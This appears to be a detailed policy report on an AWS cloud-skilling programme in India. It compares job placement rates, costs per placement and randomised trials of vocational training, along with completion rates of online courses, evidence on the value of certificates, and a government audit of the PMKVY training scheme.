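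The Magic Bus result depends heavily on how success is defined. Of 10,000 trainees, about 2,200 would count as successes instead of 3,600 if only jobs at the target salary or above were included. The figure would be about 2,800 if trainees had to both pass the exam and get a job. A partner could advertise a 47% job rate by reporting only on its certified trainees, without placing any more people. Including internships and jobs that trainees found for themselves would also raise the rate, but SoStakes's data do not show by how much.

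Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between 36% and 85%. The two courses ran in different countries and partly in different years, and their trainees may not have been equally employable when they enrolled. But until Cultus says what it will count, a future figure of "85% employed" could describe much the same outcome as "36% placed".

### What a placement cost

Mphasis's foundation gave Magic Bus 2.57 crore rupees (25.7 million) for the course. That is about 31,000 rupees for each of the 827 people who finished, or about 87,000 for each of the 295 placements. At the same cost per trainee, training 10,000 people would cost about 31 crore rupees. This figure only illustrates the scale, because the grant was probably not the full cost, as AWS supplied the course material and the learning platform, and because Cultus will save on classrooms.

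The Philippine course costs more per trainee than Magic Bus's, but perhaps less per job. Two sponsors gave 2 million pesos to help 50 people take it, according to the Inquirer (2025). That is 40,000 pesos each, or very roughly 60,000 rupees. If 85% of them find work, the cost per job would be about 70,000 rupees, somewhat below the Magic Bus figure. Capgemini's mixed academy spent about 30,000 rupees per job, based on 11.89 crore rupees for 4,005 jobs.

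The cost per placement depends on the job rate as much as on the price of teaching. If 85% of the Magic Bus trainees had found work, the same grant would have come to about 37,000 rupees per placement. Online classes at half the cost would reduce the actual figure to about 44,000 rupees, but only if as many trainees got jobs.

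## Studies that compare trainees with similar people

The job rates that re/Start's partners report include people who would have found work anyway. If 60 of 100 trainees have jobs six months after a course, and 45 of 100 similar people who never took it also have jobs by then, the course has put about 15 more people into work. Another course might place only 40 of its 100 trainees, but recruit people of whom just 15 would otherwise have found a job. That course has put about 25 more people into work, despite its lower job rate.

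The comparison group is made up of people who did not take the course, and it is hard to find people who are really similar to the trainees. Someone who applies for 12 weeks of full-day classes, passes a test in arithmetic and English and turns up for an interview is probably keener to work than a neighbour who never applied. Researchers cannot adjust for determination because nobody records it, although they can adjust for age, sex and schooling, which training companies record.

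A randomised trial avoids this problem. If a course has more suitable applicants than places, the organisers can draw lots. The two groups will then be about equally determined on average, and if both are large enough, researchers can attribute a later difference in employment to the offer of a place. None of the trials described below tested re/Start. The closest Indian evidence is a non-randomised study of a project that included an AWS course.

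### Project AMBER and ordinary government courses

The ministry, NSDC and Generation India Foundation started Project AMBER in 2021 to train 30,000 people, half of them women, for jobs in several sectors. The government and private donors were each to pay half the cost. Generation hired Mathematica, an American research company, to find out how its trainees fared.

Mathematica took its comparison group from PMKVY, the government's main short-term training scheme. It looked for PMKVY classes that prepared people for the same occupations and finished at about the same time, in the same part of India where possible. Interviewers then phoned people from both groups. Borkum, Berends and colleagues (2022) reported the first round and Borkum, Cheban and Felix (2023) reported the second, both under the title *Generation Evaluation in India and Kenya*.

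| | First round, 2022 | Second round, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations compared | Care assistants, call centre staff | Shop sales staff, call centre staff |
| People surveyed, AMBER | 348 | 459 |
| People surveyed, PMKVY | 197 | 509 |
| Response rate, AMBER | 74% | 68% |
| Response rate, PMKVY | 41% | 70% |
| Found a job within 90 days | 66% v 21% | not measured |
| In work about 15 months after the course | not measured | 44% v 25% |

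Everyone in both groups had taken a course, so the study estimates how much better AMBER's trainees did than people who took ordinary government training, not people who had no training. The World Bank, which helped to pay for AMBER, obscures this difference by calling the PMKVY trainees "counterfactuals", a word that normally refers to what would have happened without the programme.

A gap of 45 percentage points after 90 days is very large, but the first round is fairly weak evidence for it. Most PMKVY trainees did not take part in the survey, while Generation's staff had encouraged their own former trainees to answer. Mathematica also found no suitable PMKVY classes in the south, where several AMBER classes were held. Borkum and colleagues calculated that a large gap would remain even under pessimistic assumptions about the people who did not take part, but they did not attribute all of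 it to AMBER, because local job markets and the trainees themselves may have differed.

The 66% also excludes people who were not looking for work, who made up 18% of the AMBER trainees surveyed. If the same share applied to all AMBER trainees, about 54% of them had found a job within 90 days. Cultus could report a much higher job rate by also excluding people who were not looking for work.

The second round is more convincing because response rates were similar and most comparisons were within the same state. The gap at 15 months was 19 percentage points, and it shrank to 9 when Borkum and colleagues made harsh assumptions about the difference in response rates. The groups differed in schooling, with 68% of the PMKVY retail trainees having only lower secondary education, compared with 3% of AMBER's, but the gap was still 16 points among people who had finished upper secondary school.

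Motivation cannot be checked in this way. AMBER picked people who seemed committed to the job, and Mathematica treated that selection as part of AMBER's method. This approach makes sense for a government choosing between two ways of running courses, because it gets the selection along with the teaching, but it is less helpful to a young person who wants to know what the lessons will add.

Much of AMBER's early lead had gone by the second survey. About 69% of its trainees had held a job at some point since the course, but only 44% still had one. Of those who had found work but no longer had a job, almost eight in ten had left because they disliked something about it, most often the pay. Those in work earned about 12,000 rupees a month, much the same as PMKVY trainees in work. The two groups were level at about two thirds when people in further study were also counted as successes, because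 more of the PMKVY trainees were studying.

### The AWS course that Mathematica surveyed

None of these comparisons covers cloud computing. Mathematica surveyed people from AMBER's 12-week online AWS course but had no comparison group for them, because no similar publicly funded course existed. Borkum and colleagues call the course "AWS Cloud Support Practitioner", but it was very probably re/Start, since Generation uses that name when describing AMBER's AWS graduates.

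The interviewers reached 49 of the 102 people who finished the course in July 2022. About 11 months later, 76% of the 49 had paid work. That is twice the rate at Magic Bus, although the two organisations counted jobs differently. With so few people, chance could easily move the figure by ten points in either direction.

The result is encouraging for an online course, but the trainees were not typical of young people in small towns. All had at least a bachelor's degree, as the course required, and 16% had a master's. Many would presumably have found work within a year without the course. The survey doesn't show how many, so the course could have added 16 percentage points, if 60% would have found work anyway, or almost nothing, if 75% would have.

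It also does not show how many of the jobs were in cloud computing. Mathematica gives details about the jobs only for the AWS trainees combined with trainees from a Java programming course. In that group, the average wage was about 30,400 rupees a month, and two thirds of those who had found jobs held permanent contracts. Only 49% said the job was relevant to their training. That figure may slightly understate the training's relevance, because two of the three technology trainees Mathematica interviewed at length had started on what they had studied before their employers moved them to other technologies.

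In August 2023, the ministry announced that AMBER was training 1,500 people through a later, larger strand of re/Start, as SMEStreet's *MSDE's SANKALP Programme to Train 1500 Aspirants in Cloud Skills* (2023) reported. India Education Diary's *MSDE, under the SANKALP Programme, focuses on training 1500 aspirants* adds that the ministry wanted more women in technology and more people from poor families. Only 24% of the AWS trainees Mathematica surveyed were women.

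A count of how many of the 1,500 trainees finished, passed and found work would be the best guide to the new programme, because their training was online and involved the ministry, NSDC and AWS. Generation's report on AMBER gives only a combined rate for all courses, with 73% of trainees in jobs within three months, as of July 2024. By April 2025 the World Bank put the verified share at 65% and expected it to rise as more trainees found jobs.

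### Payment by results, and jobs lined up in advance

AMBER paid training companies differently from most government courses. Between 40% and 45% of a company's fee depended on trainees getting and keeping jobs, according to Generation, and the guaranteed part, which paid for the teaching, fell from 70% to 55%.

Ordinary schemes also paid for placements, but Borkum and colleagues found that these payments were small in practice. Officials took so long to verify a job that the trainee had often left it or changed phone number by the time they called. The companies earned most of their money from certifying trainees, so they had little reason to worry about what happened to them afterwards.

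AMBER was also unusual in looking for jobs before it looked for trainees. A class could begin only when employers had signed letters of intent for at least one and a half times as many jobs as there were trainees, or 45 jobs for a class of 30. Generation asked for more jobs than it needed because the letters did not bind the employers. If a class had an unusually low placement rate, Generation delayed the next one in that place until it had found out why.

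Mathematica thought these rules probably helped, and training companies told it that they had begun to line up jobs in advance on their other courses too. But the same companies credited AMBER's better results to its detailed procedures and close monitoring. AMBER also screened applicants, coached instructors and gave trainees mentors. Because it did all of this at once, the evaluation cannot show which measures mattered most. Under payment by results, a company can earn the bonus by choosing people who would have found work anyway, which raises the job rate without creating extra employment for trainees.

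The partners in the 2026 programme have announced neither feature, though both could be part of the contract. The World Bank reports that Generation worked with NSDC to include employment and job retention in its payment formula for all training companies, and that the government is extending the AMBER model to about 100,000 people under PMKVY. Similar terms may well apply if NSDC is paying Cultus, but they may not if AWS or a private donor is paying.

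Lining up jobs on AMBER's scale would be hard. With 10,000 trainees, Cultus would need letters of intent for 15,000 entry-level cloud computing jobs, though it could collect them class by class. The letters would at least show early whether the jobs existed. If Cultus could not find 45 openings for a class of 30 in Indore, it would know before the trainees had spent three months in training.

### A lottery for tailoring lessons in Delhi

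*Learning and Earning* (2014) reports what Maitra and Mani believed to be the first randomised trial of vocational training in India. Two non-profits, Pratham and SATYA, offered women in poor districts of Delhi a six-month tailoring course, two hours a day on weekdays. Research assistants drew numbered slips from a box to decide which of the 658 applicants would be offered a place; 442 women got an offer and 216 did not.

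Six months after the course, 6% of the women who had not been offered a place had paid work. The rate was about 6 percentage points higher among women who had been offered one, and the difference lasted until at least 18 months after the course. Women offered a place also worked about two and a half hours more a week and earned 138 rupees more a month in 2000 prices. This was about 150% more than the other women's average of 91 rupees, but the percentage is this large mainly because few of the women had any earnings.

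The 6-point gain is the average effect of being offered a place, including on women who never came or soon gave up. Only 56% of those with an offer completed the course. If the offer made no difference to the others, the effect on those who finished was about 11 points (6 divided by 0.56). Maitra and Mani reach the same figure with a fuller calculation. A programme that loses half its trainees can therefore be quite good for those who stay but achieve little for each place it pays for.

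Women who had finished secondary school were 25 percentage points more likely to complete the course, and a longer walk to the training centre made dropping out more likely. Online classes remove the walk but don't address illness, childcare or disapproving relatives, which were among the main reasons women gave for leaving.

The trial's main results cover only the 439 women whom researchers interviewed in all three surveys, a third fewer than had applied, although the women lost from the two groups do not seem to have differed much. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to re/Start is that a beginner in cloud support generally needs an employer, whereas a woman who learns to sew can buy a machine and take orders from neighbours, as several of the applicants hoped to do.

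### Adding digital skills to a beauty course

A much larger trial had less encouraging results. *Smart Skilling* (Afridi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,956 women who had applied for beauty courses in Delhi and Bengaluru in 2023 and 2024. A lottery gave 742 of them a place on the ordinary course, with two months of classes and three months of work in a salon. It gave another 739 the same course plus 76 hours on digital and general workplace skills, and the remaining 475 got no place. The researchers interviewed 95% of the women again about ten months after the courses began.

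Neither course significantly raised the share of women in work compared with women who had no place on either course, but the longer course changed the kind of work they did. Women with a place on it were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be self-employed than those without any place, 3.6 points more likely to work in the beauty business, as they had wanted, and 7.5 points more likely to use social media for business. The ordinary course had no such effects, and women who took it became less satisfied in several respects, perhaps because it had raised hopes that were not met.

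The trial may have understated the benefit, because almost 12% of the women who had lost the lottery got onto the ordinary course anyway, and only half of those with a place on the longer course enrolled for the extra lessons. The second survey also came only about five months after the training ended, and some women may have needed longer to find clients. Even so, a trial of this size would probably have detected an employment effect as large as the one AMBER seemed to have over PMKVY.

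The digital lessons took 28 hours and taught women to use a phone safely, present their work online and reach customers through social media. They are closer to the new programme's foundational track than to re/Start, but they helped the women sell a service they were also learning to provide. A general introduction to cloud computing does not help a beautician or a tailor sell their services, so the result is only weak support for teaching AWS basics to 150,000 people.

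### Telling trainees about the jobs

Another Indian trial tested whether trainees would do better if they knew what jobs awaited them. It took place within DDU-GKY, a large government scheme that trains unemployed rural young people, mostly in residential centres. The scheme guarantees every trainee a job offer, but it placed only 60% of them in jobs between 2014 and 2023. Staff told the researchers that many trainees turned down the jobs, often because they learned too late what the work was or that it was in another state.

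J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes one such trial in *Improving Youth Employment with Job Information during Vocational Training in India*. Researchers randomly assigned 86 classes in Bihar and Jharkhand to two groups. Trainees in 42 classes had two extra sessions. In the first, early in the course, staff gave them a list of jobs that might be available. In the second, shortly before the end, they learned which jobs were available, with the employer, place and pay. The other 44 classes had the usual course. J-PAL gives the total as 2,488 trainees, although its figures for the two groups add up to 2,580.

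The sessions did not change the overall dropout rate or the quality of the placements. But among people who got jobs through the scheme, 62% of those who had not attended the sessions stayed in the job for at least five months, and the rate was 11 percentage points higher among those who had. This increase occurred only among men. The researchers think the information helped people decide whether to continue. Trainees with more schooling became more likely to leave the course, probably because they had better options elsewhere, and there were signs that those with less schooling became more likely to stay.

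The comparison of job retention is a little less reliable than a lottery would normally make it, because it covers only people who took jobs, and the sessions may have changed who those people were. That may be how the sessions worked. Either way, they cost very little, and Cultus could use one to tell applicants before the course what a support technician earns, whether the job involves night shifts and how likely they are to have to move. This would be worth an hour, because many of AMBER's workers left over disappointment with their pay.

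### Technology courses abroad, and the average effect

The trial closest in subject to re/Start comes from New York. It was part of WorkAdvance, a study that enrolled people from 2011 to 2013. The research organisation MDRC used a lottery to decide which applicants to four American training organisations got a place. One of the four was Per Scholas, which now also teaches re/Start but then prepared low-income adults for IT support jobs. Applicants who got a place at Per Scholas later earned substantially more than those who did not, and the gain was larger than at the other three.

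The Per Scholas trial is good evidence that a technology course for beginners can work. But AWS did not start re/Start until 2017, so the trial tested Per Scholas's way of running a course, not the AWS material. Per Scholas screened applicants strictly, knew local employers well and taught in classrooms, in a city with many IT jobs.

Most job training does much less. Borkum and colleagues summarise a 2017 review by the economist David McKenzie of 12 randomised evaluations in low- and middle-income countries. Nine measured employment, and the offer of training raised it by an average of 2 percentage points. Three of the nine found an effect that chance could not easily explain. Earnings rose by an average of 17%, but a few high results pulled that up, and the median was 11%. The share of people in formal jobs, which typically come with benefits such as health insurance, rose by almost 4 percentage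 points, so some trainees may have moved to better work without adding to the number employed.

Borkum and colleagues add five later studies, with equally mixed results. The best result came from Uganda, where offering six months' training at well-regarded colleges raised employment by an average of 9 percentage points over three years. The researchers there credited the intensity of the training, the colleges' reputation, the choice of trades that were short of workers, and payments that gave colleges a reason to prevent dropouts. In Namibia, scholarships helped many more people complete vocational courses, but there was no sign that this raised employment, possibly because the colleges had not properly assessed which skills employers wanted.

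The more successful courses tend to be long, practical and linked to real demand for the work. But a project in Rwanda combined vocational lessons with work-readiness training and a three-month internship, and had no real effect on employment after two years. Few of these studies tested one feature at a time, so the pattern doesn't establish which features make a course succeed. Re/Start is intensive and practical, which counts in its favour. Whether it is linked to demand depends on the employers that Cultus can find.

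### From small courses to 10,000 people online

Applying these effects to 10,000 re/Start places gives much smaller numbers than the job rates do. At the average effect of 2 percentage points, the programme would put 200 more people into work than would have found it anyway. At the Delhi tailoring course's 6 points it would be 600, and at Uganda's 9 points, 900. The programme could do better than all of these, because most of the trials covered other trades and less educated people. But if 3,600 of the 10,000 found jobs, as the Magic Bus rate would imply, that would not mean the course had caused all 3,600.

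Cultus could widen the difference by selecting the most capable foundational learners. The training's effect might be larger if Cultus chose people who could manage the course but had poor prospects without it, such as graduates of little-known colleges with no industry contacts, though they would also be harder to place in jobs.

AMBER's AWS course was online and most of the people surveyed had jobs, so teaching online is probably not the main obstacle. But AMBER gave its online classes a lot of support. Every two instructors shared an assistant, and each senior coach supervised about eight instructors by sitting in on lessons or reviewing recordings. To finish in a year with groups of 30, Cultus would need to run 83 classes at once, which under the same arrangement would take 83 instructors, about 42 assistants and about 10 coaches. AMBER already had trouble finding and keeping good instructors,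 because those with industry experience could earn more elsewhere. Trainees also found it hard to concentrate through full days of online lessons.

AMBER's online courses did not remove the need to move, either, because each was attached to a training centre in a particular city, which supplied the instructors, and the jobs were mostly in that city. Borkum and colleagues note that technology jobs were concentrated in a few cities, but that these trainees could move more easily than shop or call centre staff because the trainees were older and better paid. The ministry's hope that people will train and work in their home towns therefore goes beyond what AMBER showed.

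A trial can also easily miss the effect of a large programme on the job market. The women in the Delhi tailoring trial were only 9% of those eligible in their districts, too few to have much effect on the local market for tailors. Ten thousand new applicants for beginners' cloud jobs might compete with one another, or take jobs that other graduates would have had. If those graduates include people who lost a lottery for places on the course, comparing them with the winners makes the course look better than it is, because the losers' employment falls while the winners' rises.

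The programme is still well suited to a randomised test. If more people qualify for re/Start than Cultus can teach, Cultus could admit some of them by lottery, then phone both those admitted and those turned away a year later. With 1,000 people in each group and good response rates, researchers could reliably detect a difference in employment of about 6 percentage points, or less than 4 points with 3,000 in each group. The lottery would cost almost nothing because Cultus would have to turn people away anyway, but NSDC would need to arrange it before the first classes fill up.

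## What is known about online courses and certificates

About 140,000 of the programme's 150,000 learners will study only alone, at their own pace. Most people who sign up for free online courses of that kind do not finish them. The re/Start students will also study online, but with an instructor, a group and a timetable, so they are probably much more likely to finish.

### How many people finish

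The closest Indian comparison for the foundational track is Skilling for AI Readiness (SOAR), which the same ministry began in July 2025. KNN India's *AI Skilling Gains Momentum As SOAR Enrolment Crosses 1.9 Lakh Mark* (2026) describes SOAR's free courses as online and self-paced. By March 2026, about 230,000 people had enrolled in the first four courses and nearly 29,800 (13%) had earned a certificate, according to Telecomlive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*. Officials said that a rate of 5% to 15% was normal for free online courses, and that many learners might have paused rather than given up.

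The certification rate has risen since March. According to *AI joins India's Skills Mission* (Narayan, 2026), by August the ministry had expanded SOAR to 50 courses, with more than 517,000 people enrolled and more than 100,000 certified. That is a rate of about 19%. There was roughly one new certificate for every four new enrolments after March, but some of those certificates presumably went to people who had enrolled earlier, and the newer courses may be shorter or easier.

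Completion is much lower on SWAYAM, the education ministry's large platform for free school and university courses. In February 2025 a parliamentary committee found that less than 4% of enrolled students had completed their courses since 2017, according to Careers360's *Less than 4% students completed SWAYAM courses since 2017* (2025). The committee also noted complaints of outdated content and overcrowded virtual classrooms.

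*NTA SWAYAM Certificate Trends* (Kirti, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown but no source for its counts. By early 2024, SWAYAM had more than 40 million enrolments, 1.25 million completions (3% of enrolments) and 655,000 certificates (1.6%). But its 12.1 million users had enrolled in more than three courses each on average, and someone who tries four courses and finishes only the one they like adds three enrolments without a completion. If each completion was by a different person, about 10% of users finished a course.

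The completion rate for FutureSkills PRIME, the electronics and IT ministry's retraining programme, also depends on who is counted as a learner. Lokmat Times reported in December that about 1.86 million people had signed up on its website and 337,000 had completed a course. That is 18% of those who signed up, but 39% of the 865,000 whom the government counted as enrolled or trained.

Andhra Pradesh did far better. Of the 153,783 people there who enrolled in the programme's AI and data courses over three years, 108,895 (71%) earned a certificate, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh leads nation in AI and big data certifications*. The article attributes this to a concerted effort by the state. If colleges enrolled whole classes, for example, or gave students credit for the certificate, that could explain much of the difference.

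### What 150,000 enrolments could yield

The table applies three of these rates to the foundational track.

| Record | What the rate measures | Rate | Result for 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAYAM, to early 2024 | Completions per enrolment | 3% | 4,700 |
| SOAR, August 2026 | People certified, out of those enrolled | 19% | 29,000 |
| FutureSkills PRIME, Andhra Pradesh | People certified, out of those enrolled | 71% | 106,000 |

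SOAR is probably the best guide to how many learners will finish, because the same ministry runs it and the subject is similar. re/Start has places for only one learner in fifteen, but if learners have to finish the lessons first and do so at SOAR's rate, there would be places for about one in three finishers. At SWAYAM's rate, too few learners would finish for Cultus to fill the places. It needs nearly 7% to finish, and in practice more, since many finishers will not be free for full-time classes.

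All this assumes that the target of 150,000 refers to people who enrol. If it refers to people who finish, the partners would need close to 800,000 enrolments at SOAR's completion rate, which is more than SOAR has attracted.

None of these counts measures learning. A shop assistant who only wants to know what the cloud is might learn that from two lessons and leave, and would be counted as a dropout. An IT graduate who already knows the material might click through it all in an evening to get the certificate. Cultus could measure learning better by giving learners the same short test before and after the lessons, but most of those who give up would miss the second test.

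### What helps people finish

Planning exercises made online students more active in the first few weeks but did not raise the share who finished, according to Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020). *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education* tested these exercises and similar ideas on about 270,000 students in 247 online courses. Reminders and planning exercises are inexpensive and had looked promising in early trials. Asking committed students to plan when they would study raised completion by 29%, according to the review *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*.

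In another exercise, learners connected the course with their own values. This raised completion among people in developing countries, but only in courses where they had been finishing less often than others. Kizilcec and colleagues concluded that expanding such measures from small trials to many different courses can cut their average effect to a tenth.

Choosing the right exercise for each learner doesn't seem to help much either. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) reanalysed data on nearly 200,000 of these students and estimated that personalising the exercise would raise completion by 0.18 percentage points, give or take 0.26. Among 150,000 learners, that would be about 270 more finishers, though there might be none.

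The medical review also reports that email reminders got more trainee doctors to complete their assessments, though the effect was modest and the organisers had to send them repeatedly. In another study, personalised reminders raised clicks on course material from 415 to 778 in one group of courses. More clicks may mean more study, but they don't show that more people finished the courses.

Cultus could send reminders on the foundational track, but the partners have announced no deadlines, tutors or study groups for it. Re/Start classes have fixed dates, an instructor, mentors and other trainees who notice when someone is missing. Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023), in *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*, draw a similar distinction between volunteers on open courses and school pupils, whose online study also depends on their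 teachers and schools.

Taught courses tend to keep more of their students. Magic Bus lost fewer than 5% of its re/Start trainees, but it had interviewed them all first, so having a teacher does not fully explain the low dropout rate.

Some taught courses do less well. PMKVY had enrolled 53,449 people in courses for AI jobs by the end of June 2026. Of these, 73% had completed their training and 48% had a certificate, according to Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026). The certified share ranged from 32% for data quality analysts to 72% for "AI DevOps" engineers, who help release and run software. Some trainees may still have been waiting for assessment, so the final certification rates could be higher.

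### Online teaching and classrooms

By 2021, Amazon was describing re/Start in India as "virtual training by an expert instructor", but there is still no fair comparison with classroom training. Project AMBER's online AWS course had no comparison group, and the re/Start partners that used classrooms recruited different people and counted jobs differently.

Evidence from universities is more encouraging about learning than about hiring. *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Chirikov and colleagues, which found that online platforms could teach college science and engineering as well as ordinary classes and at lower cost. It also describes two experiments in which researchers sent invented CVs to employers, and online degrees helped applicants less than traditional ones. A three-month course is not a degree, so employers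 might care less about how a re/Start graduate studied, but the result gives Cultus a reason to check whether they do.

Cloud computing is probably easier to teach online than most trades, because trainees work on remote servers even when they are in a classroom. A trainee beautician, by contrast, has to practise on people in person. An online instructor can watch a trainee's shared screen and point out a wrong firewall rule. But a classroom provides computers, desks and a reliable connection, and lets the instructor see who looks confused.

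### Whether showing a certificate gets people jobs

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Athey and Palikot ran with Coursera, an online course company. It covered 880,000 people who lived in developing countries or had no college degree, and who had earned a certificate in business or a technical subject between September 2022 and March 2023. Coursera randomly chose half of them to receive up to two messages encouraging them to add the certificate to LinkedIn, with a button that did it in two clicks. The others could still add it by hand.

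Athey and Palikot then looked at the LinkedIn profiles of about 37,000 of these people, 8 to 12 months later. In the group without messages, 17.3% had reported a new job. The messages cost almost nothing to send and raised this share slightly, by 1 percentage point. For technology and management jobs, the increase was 1.2 points, from 12.7%.

The messages helped people with the poorest job prospects most. Athey and Palikot used education and work history to predict who would find a job without the messages. In the group with the lowest predicted chances, the messages raised the share with a new job from 11% by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimated gains for everyone else were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

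The effect of the certificate itself is less certain. The messages raised the share of people showing it by only 2.8 percentage points (the figure of 17 in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in per cent). If the whole gain in jobs came from those few people, showing a certificate raised their chance of a new job by about 24 points, but the margin of error runs from close to zero to nearly 50.

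One line on a profile also seems unlikely to more than double someone's chances. The messages asked learners whether they wanted to "boost" their careers, which may have prompted some to start applying for jobs. Athey and Palikot found no sign that the messages had led people to write fuller profiles, but that check would not detect extra applications. Across the whole experiment, only about one in seven certificates was viewed by anyone other than its owner.

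Surveys of recruiters suggest much larger effects. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in Britain and the United States, and asked whom they would interview. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 to 15 percentage points. Microsoft, which sells AI products, funded the work through its AI Economy Institute.

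A certificate added little to listing the skills. Stephany and colleagues stress one exception, office assistants with less education, who did best with a university certificate, though its estimated advantage over self-reported skills was small and well within the margin of error. For software engineers with less education, a certificate from a technology company did no better than self-reported skills.

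These recruiters had to choose between two people, so their choices show whom they preferred but not how many they would call. An employer with 300 applications for one support job can ignore both. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers sent applications to real job advertisements. Adding programming and data skills raised the callback rate by only 1 percentage point. That is much closer to the Coursera result, and is probably a better guide to the effect of adding one line to a CV.

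### What this means for an AWS certificate

The Coursera result is fairly relevant to the new programme because about 90% of the people in the experiment lived in developing countries, and the courses they had finished included AWS Cloud Practitioner Essentials, which covers much the same material as the foundational track. If 29,000 learners finished that track with a certificate, and reminders to show it helped them as much as they helped Coursera's learners, about 290 more people would report a new job within the year. Cultus could send the reminders as two automatic messages, but the partners have not said whether the lessons lead to a certificate.

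That figure may be too high, because the people whose profiles Athey and Palikot studied had an average of three years' work experience. A 21-year-old in a small town may have no LinkedIn profile and little besides a certificate to put on one. Also, some of the "new jobs" were new positions with the same employer.

More importantly, everyone in the experiment had already finished a course, so it tested only whether showing a certificate helps. It can't tell us whether spending three months earning one is worthwhile, or explain why 47% of Magic Bus's certified trainees had jobs compared with only 18% of the other trainees.

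Employers may trust the AWS exam more than a certificate for finishing a course, because candidates have to pass a supervised test, but none of these experiments measured its value. In the recruiter survey, some of the software engineers with at least a bachelor's degree held an AWS certificate, but the researchers included it only to compare AI credentials with other kinds. Any advantage may shrink as more people hold the certificate. If 6,000 re/Start graduates pass and many apply to the same firms, it will no longer help those firms choose between them.

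### A computer, a connection and free weekdays

With online classes, trainees don't have to move to Bengaluru or Delhi and pay rent there for three months without a wage. People who can't leave home can also take the course, such as a woman whose family would not let her live alone in another city. But each trainee has to find their own computer and internet connection, which a training centre would normally supply.

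Many students may not have a computer with internet access. Careers360 reports that the parliamentary committee that criticised SWAYAM cited 2022 figures from the charity Oxfam India. In those figures, only 4% of students from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and 7% of those from Other Backward Classes, had one. Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes are the official names for groups that have long faced discrimination or disadvantage.

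The figures are four years old, do not come from an official survey, and do not separate smaller cities from villages. People who apply for a cloud course are also more likely than most to own a laptop. But even if ownership among applicants were five times as high, most applicants from these groups would still not own one. A phone would be enough for the foundational lessons, but not for re/Start.

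Lending laptops would not be very expensive, because each machine could serve one group after another. Cultus would need about 840 laptops to teach 28 groups of 30 at once, which would be enough to train everyone within three years. If each laptop cost 30,000 rupees, the total would be about 2.5 crore rupees (25 million), or 2,500 rupees per trainee. That is less than a tenth of what Mphasis's foundation paid for each person who finished the Magic Bus course. Repairs, losses and mobile data for trainees without broadband would cost extra.

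Lending equipment does not help people who have to earn money during the day, because re/Start takes as many hours online as it does in person. As planned, the course best suits a graduate who lives with their parents in a city like Indore, already has a laptop and can go three months without a wage. Evening classes spread over a longer period would let people with day jobs take part, but more of them might drop out because they would have less time and energy to study.

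## What audits and official records show about earlier training targets

Government auditors have reviewed NSDC's work on training targets far larger than 150,000. PMKVY, the main short-term training scheme, aimed to train or certify 13.2 million people between 2015 and 2022 and certified 11 million. About half of them received certificates for skills they already had, with little or no training. The scheme recorded jobs for 2.3 million people.

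These figures come from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), who audits government spending. CAG's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025) covers the first three phases of the scheme, from July 2015 to March 2022. The government released 10,194 crore rupees (about 102 billion) for these phases. Auditors analysed the scheme's national database and examined files at the ministry, at NSDC and in eight states. In seven of those states, they also surveyed 1,045 trainees and selected 90 training centres to inspect, four of which were closed. They did most of this work in late 2022, but Parliament received the results only on 18 December 2025, according to a CAG press release (2025).

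The PMKVY audit is useful evidence of how the ministry and NSDC count people and check what training companies tell them. It does not indicate how well Cultus will teach cloud computing, because PMKVY mostly taught trades such as tailoring and retail sales.

### How the scheme met its numbers

PMKVY's ordinary courses lasted 200 to 600 hours and were meant for unemployed people and school or college dropouts. These courses and some special projects produced 5.6 million certificates, 74% of their target. The other 5.4 million certificates went to people such as working electricians, whom an assessor tested after at most 80 hours of preparation. That part of the scheme reached 97% of its target.

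The cheaper certificates also made up for a shortage of money. In June 2018 the committee running PMKVY learned that it would need another 6,600 crore rupees to train as many people as planned. It cut the training target for the centrally managed part of the scheme from about 4 million to 3 million, and raised the target for certifying existing skills from 4 million to 6.8 million. The combined target therefore rose by almost 2 million, although fewer people were to be trained. The ministry said it also wanted to reach the many workers who had skills but no certificate. That is a reasonable aim, but certifying existing skills doesn't help someone who is out of work and has no trade.

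The AWS programme also combines cheap online lessons with expensive re/Start classes. If Cultus struggled to fill or staff its classes, the partners could still pass 150,000 by enrolling more people in the online lessons, and a single total would not show how many people took each.

### Records that auditors could not use

Auditors tried to contact 4,330 people who had earned certificates between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the emails bounced. The auditors had to abandon the survey because they received only 171 replies, 131 of which came from one email address or from addresses belonging to the training companies.

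In the database for the second and third phases, 53 email addresses were listed for 4.4 million trainees, and a single phone number was listed for 6,759. Bank details were missing or obviously empty for almost 95% of the 9.6 million people certified, although the scheme owed each of them a 500-rupee reward.

The ministry replied that many trainees were farmers or building workers who were unlikely to have email. It had paid the rewards into bank accounts linked to Aadhaar, India's national identity number, so it did not need separate bank details. This explains the blank fields fairly well. But by October 2024 only 64% of those people had received the money, and although a payment shows that a person exists, it doesn't show that they attended a course. Re/Start trainees need email to study online, so Cultus should find it much easier to keep in touch with them.

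Attendance records were poor too. From April 2018 the scheme required fingerprint or similar biometric checks linked to Aadhaar, but only 13% of the ordinary and special classes held after that date complied. Auditors found the equipment missing or broken in 24 of the 86 open centres they inspected. In Bihar, Odisha and Rajasthan, some trainees took the final assessment without the required 70% attendance. The ministry blamed bad connections, the pandemic and difficulty buying devices. It said that 85% of trainees were registered for biometric attendance by January 2025, which would be a big improvement if they also use it.

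### Which jobs counted

Of the 5.6 million people who earned certificates after training, 41% had a recorded job. The rate falls to about 32% if everyone who trained is included. It also varied by phase: 17% in the first, 51% in the second and 13% in the third.

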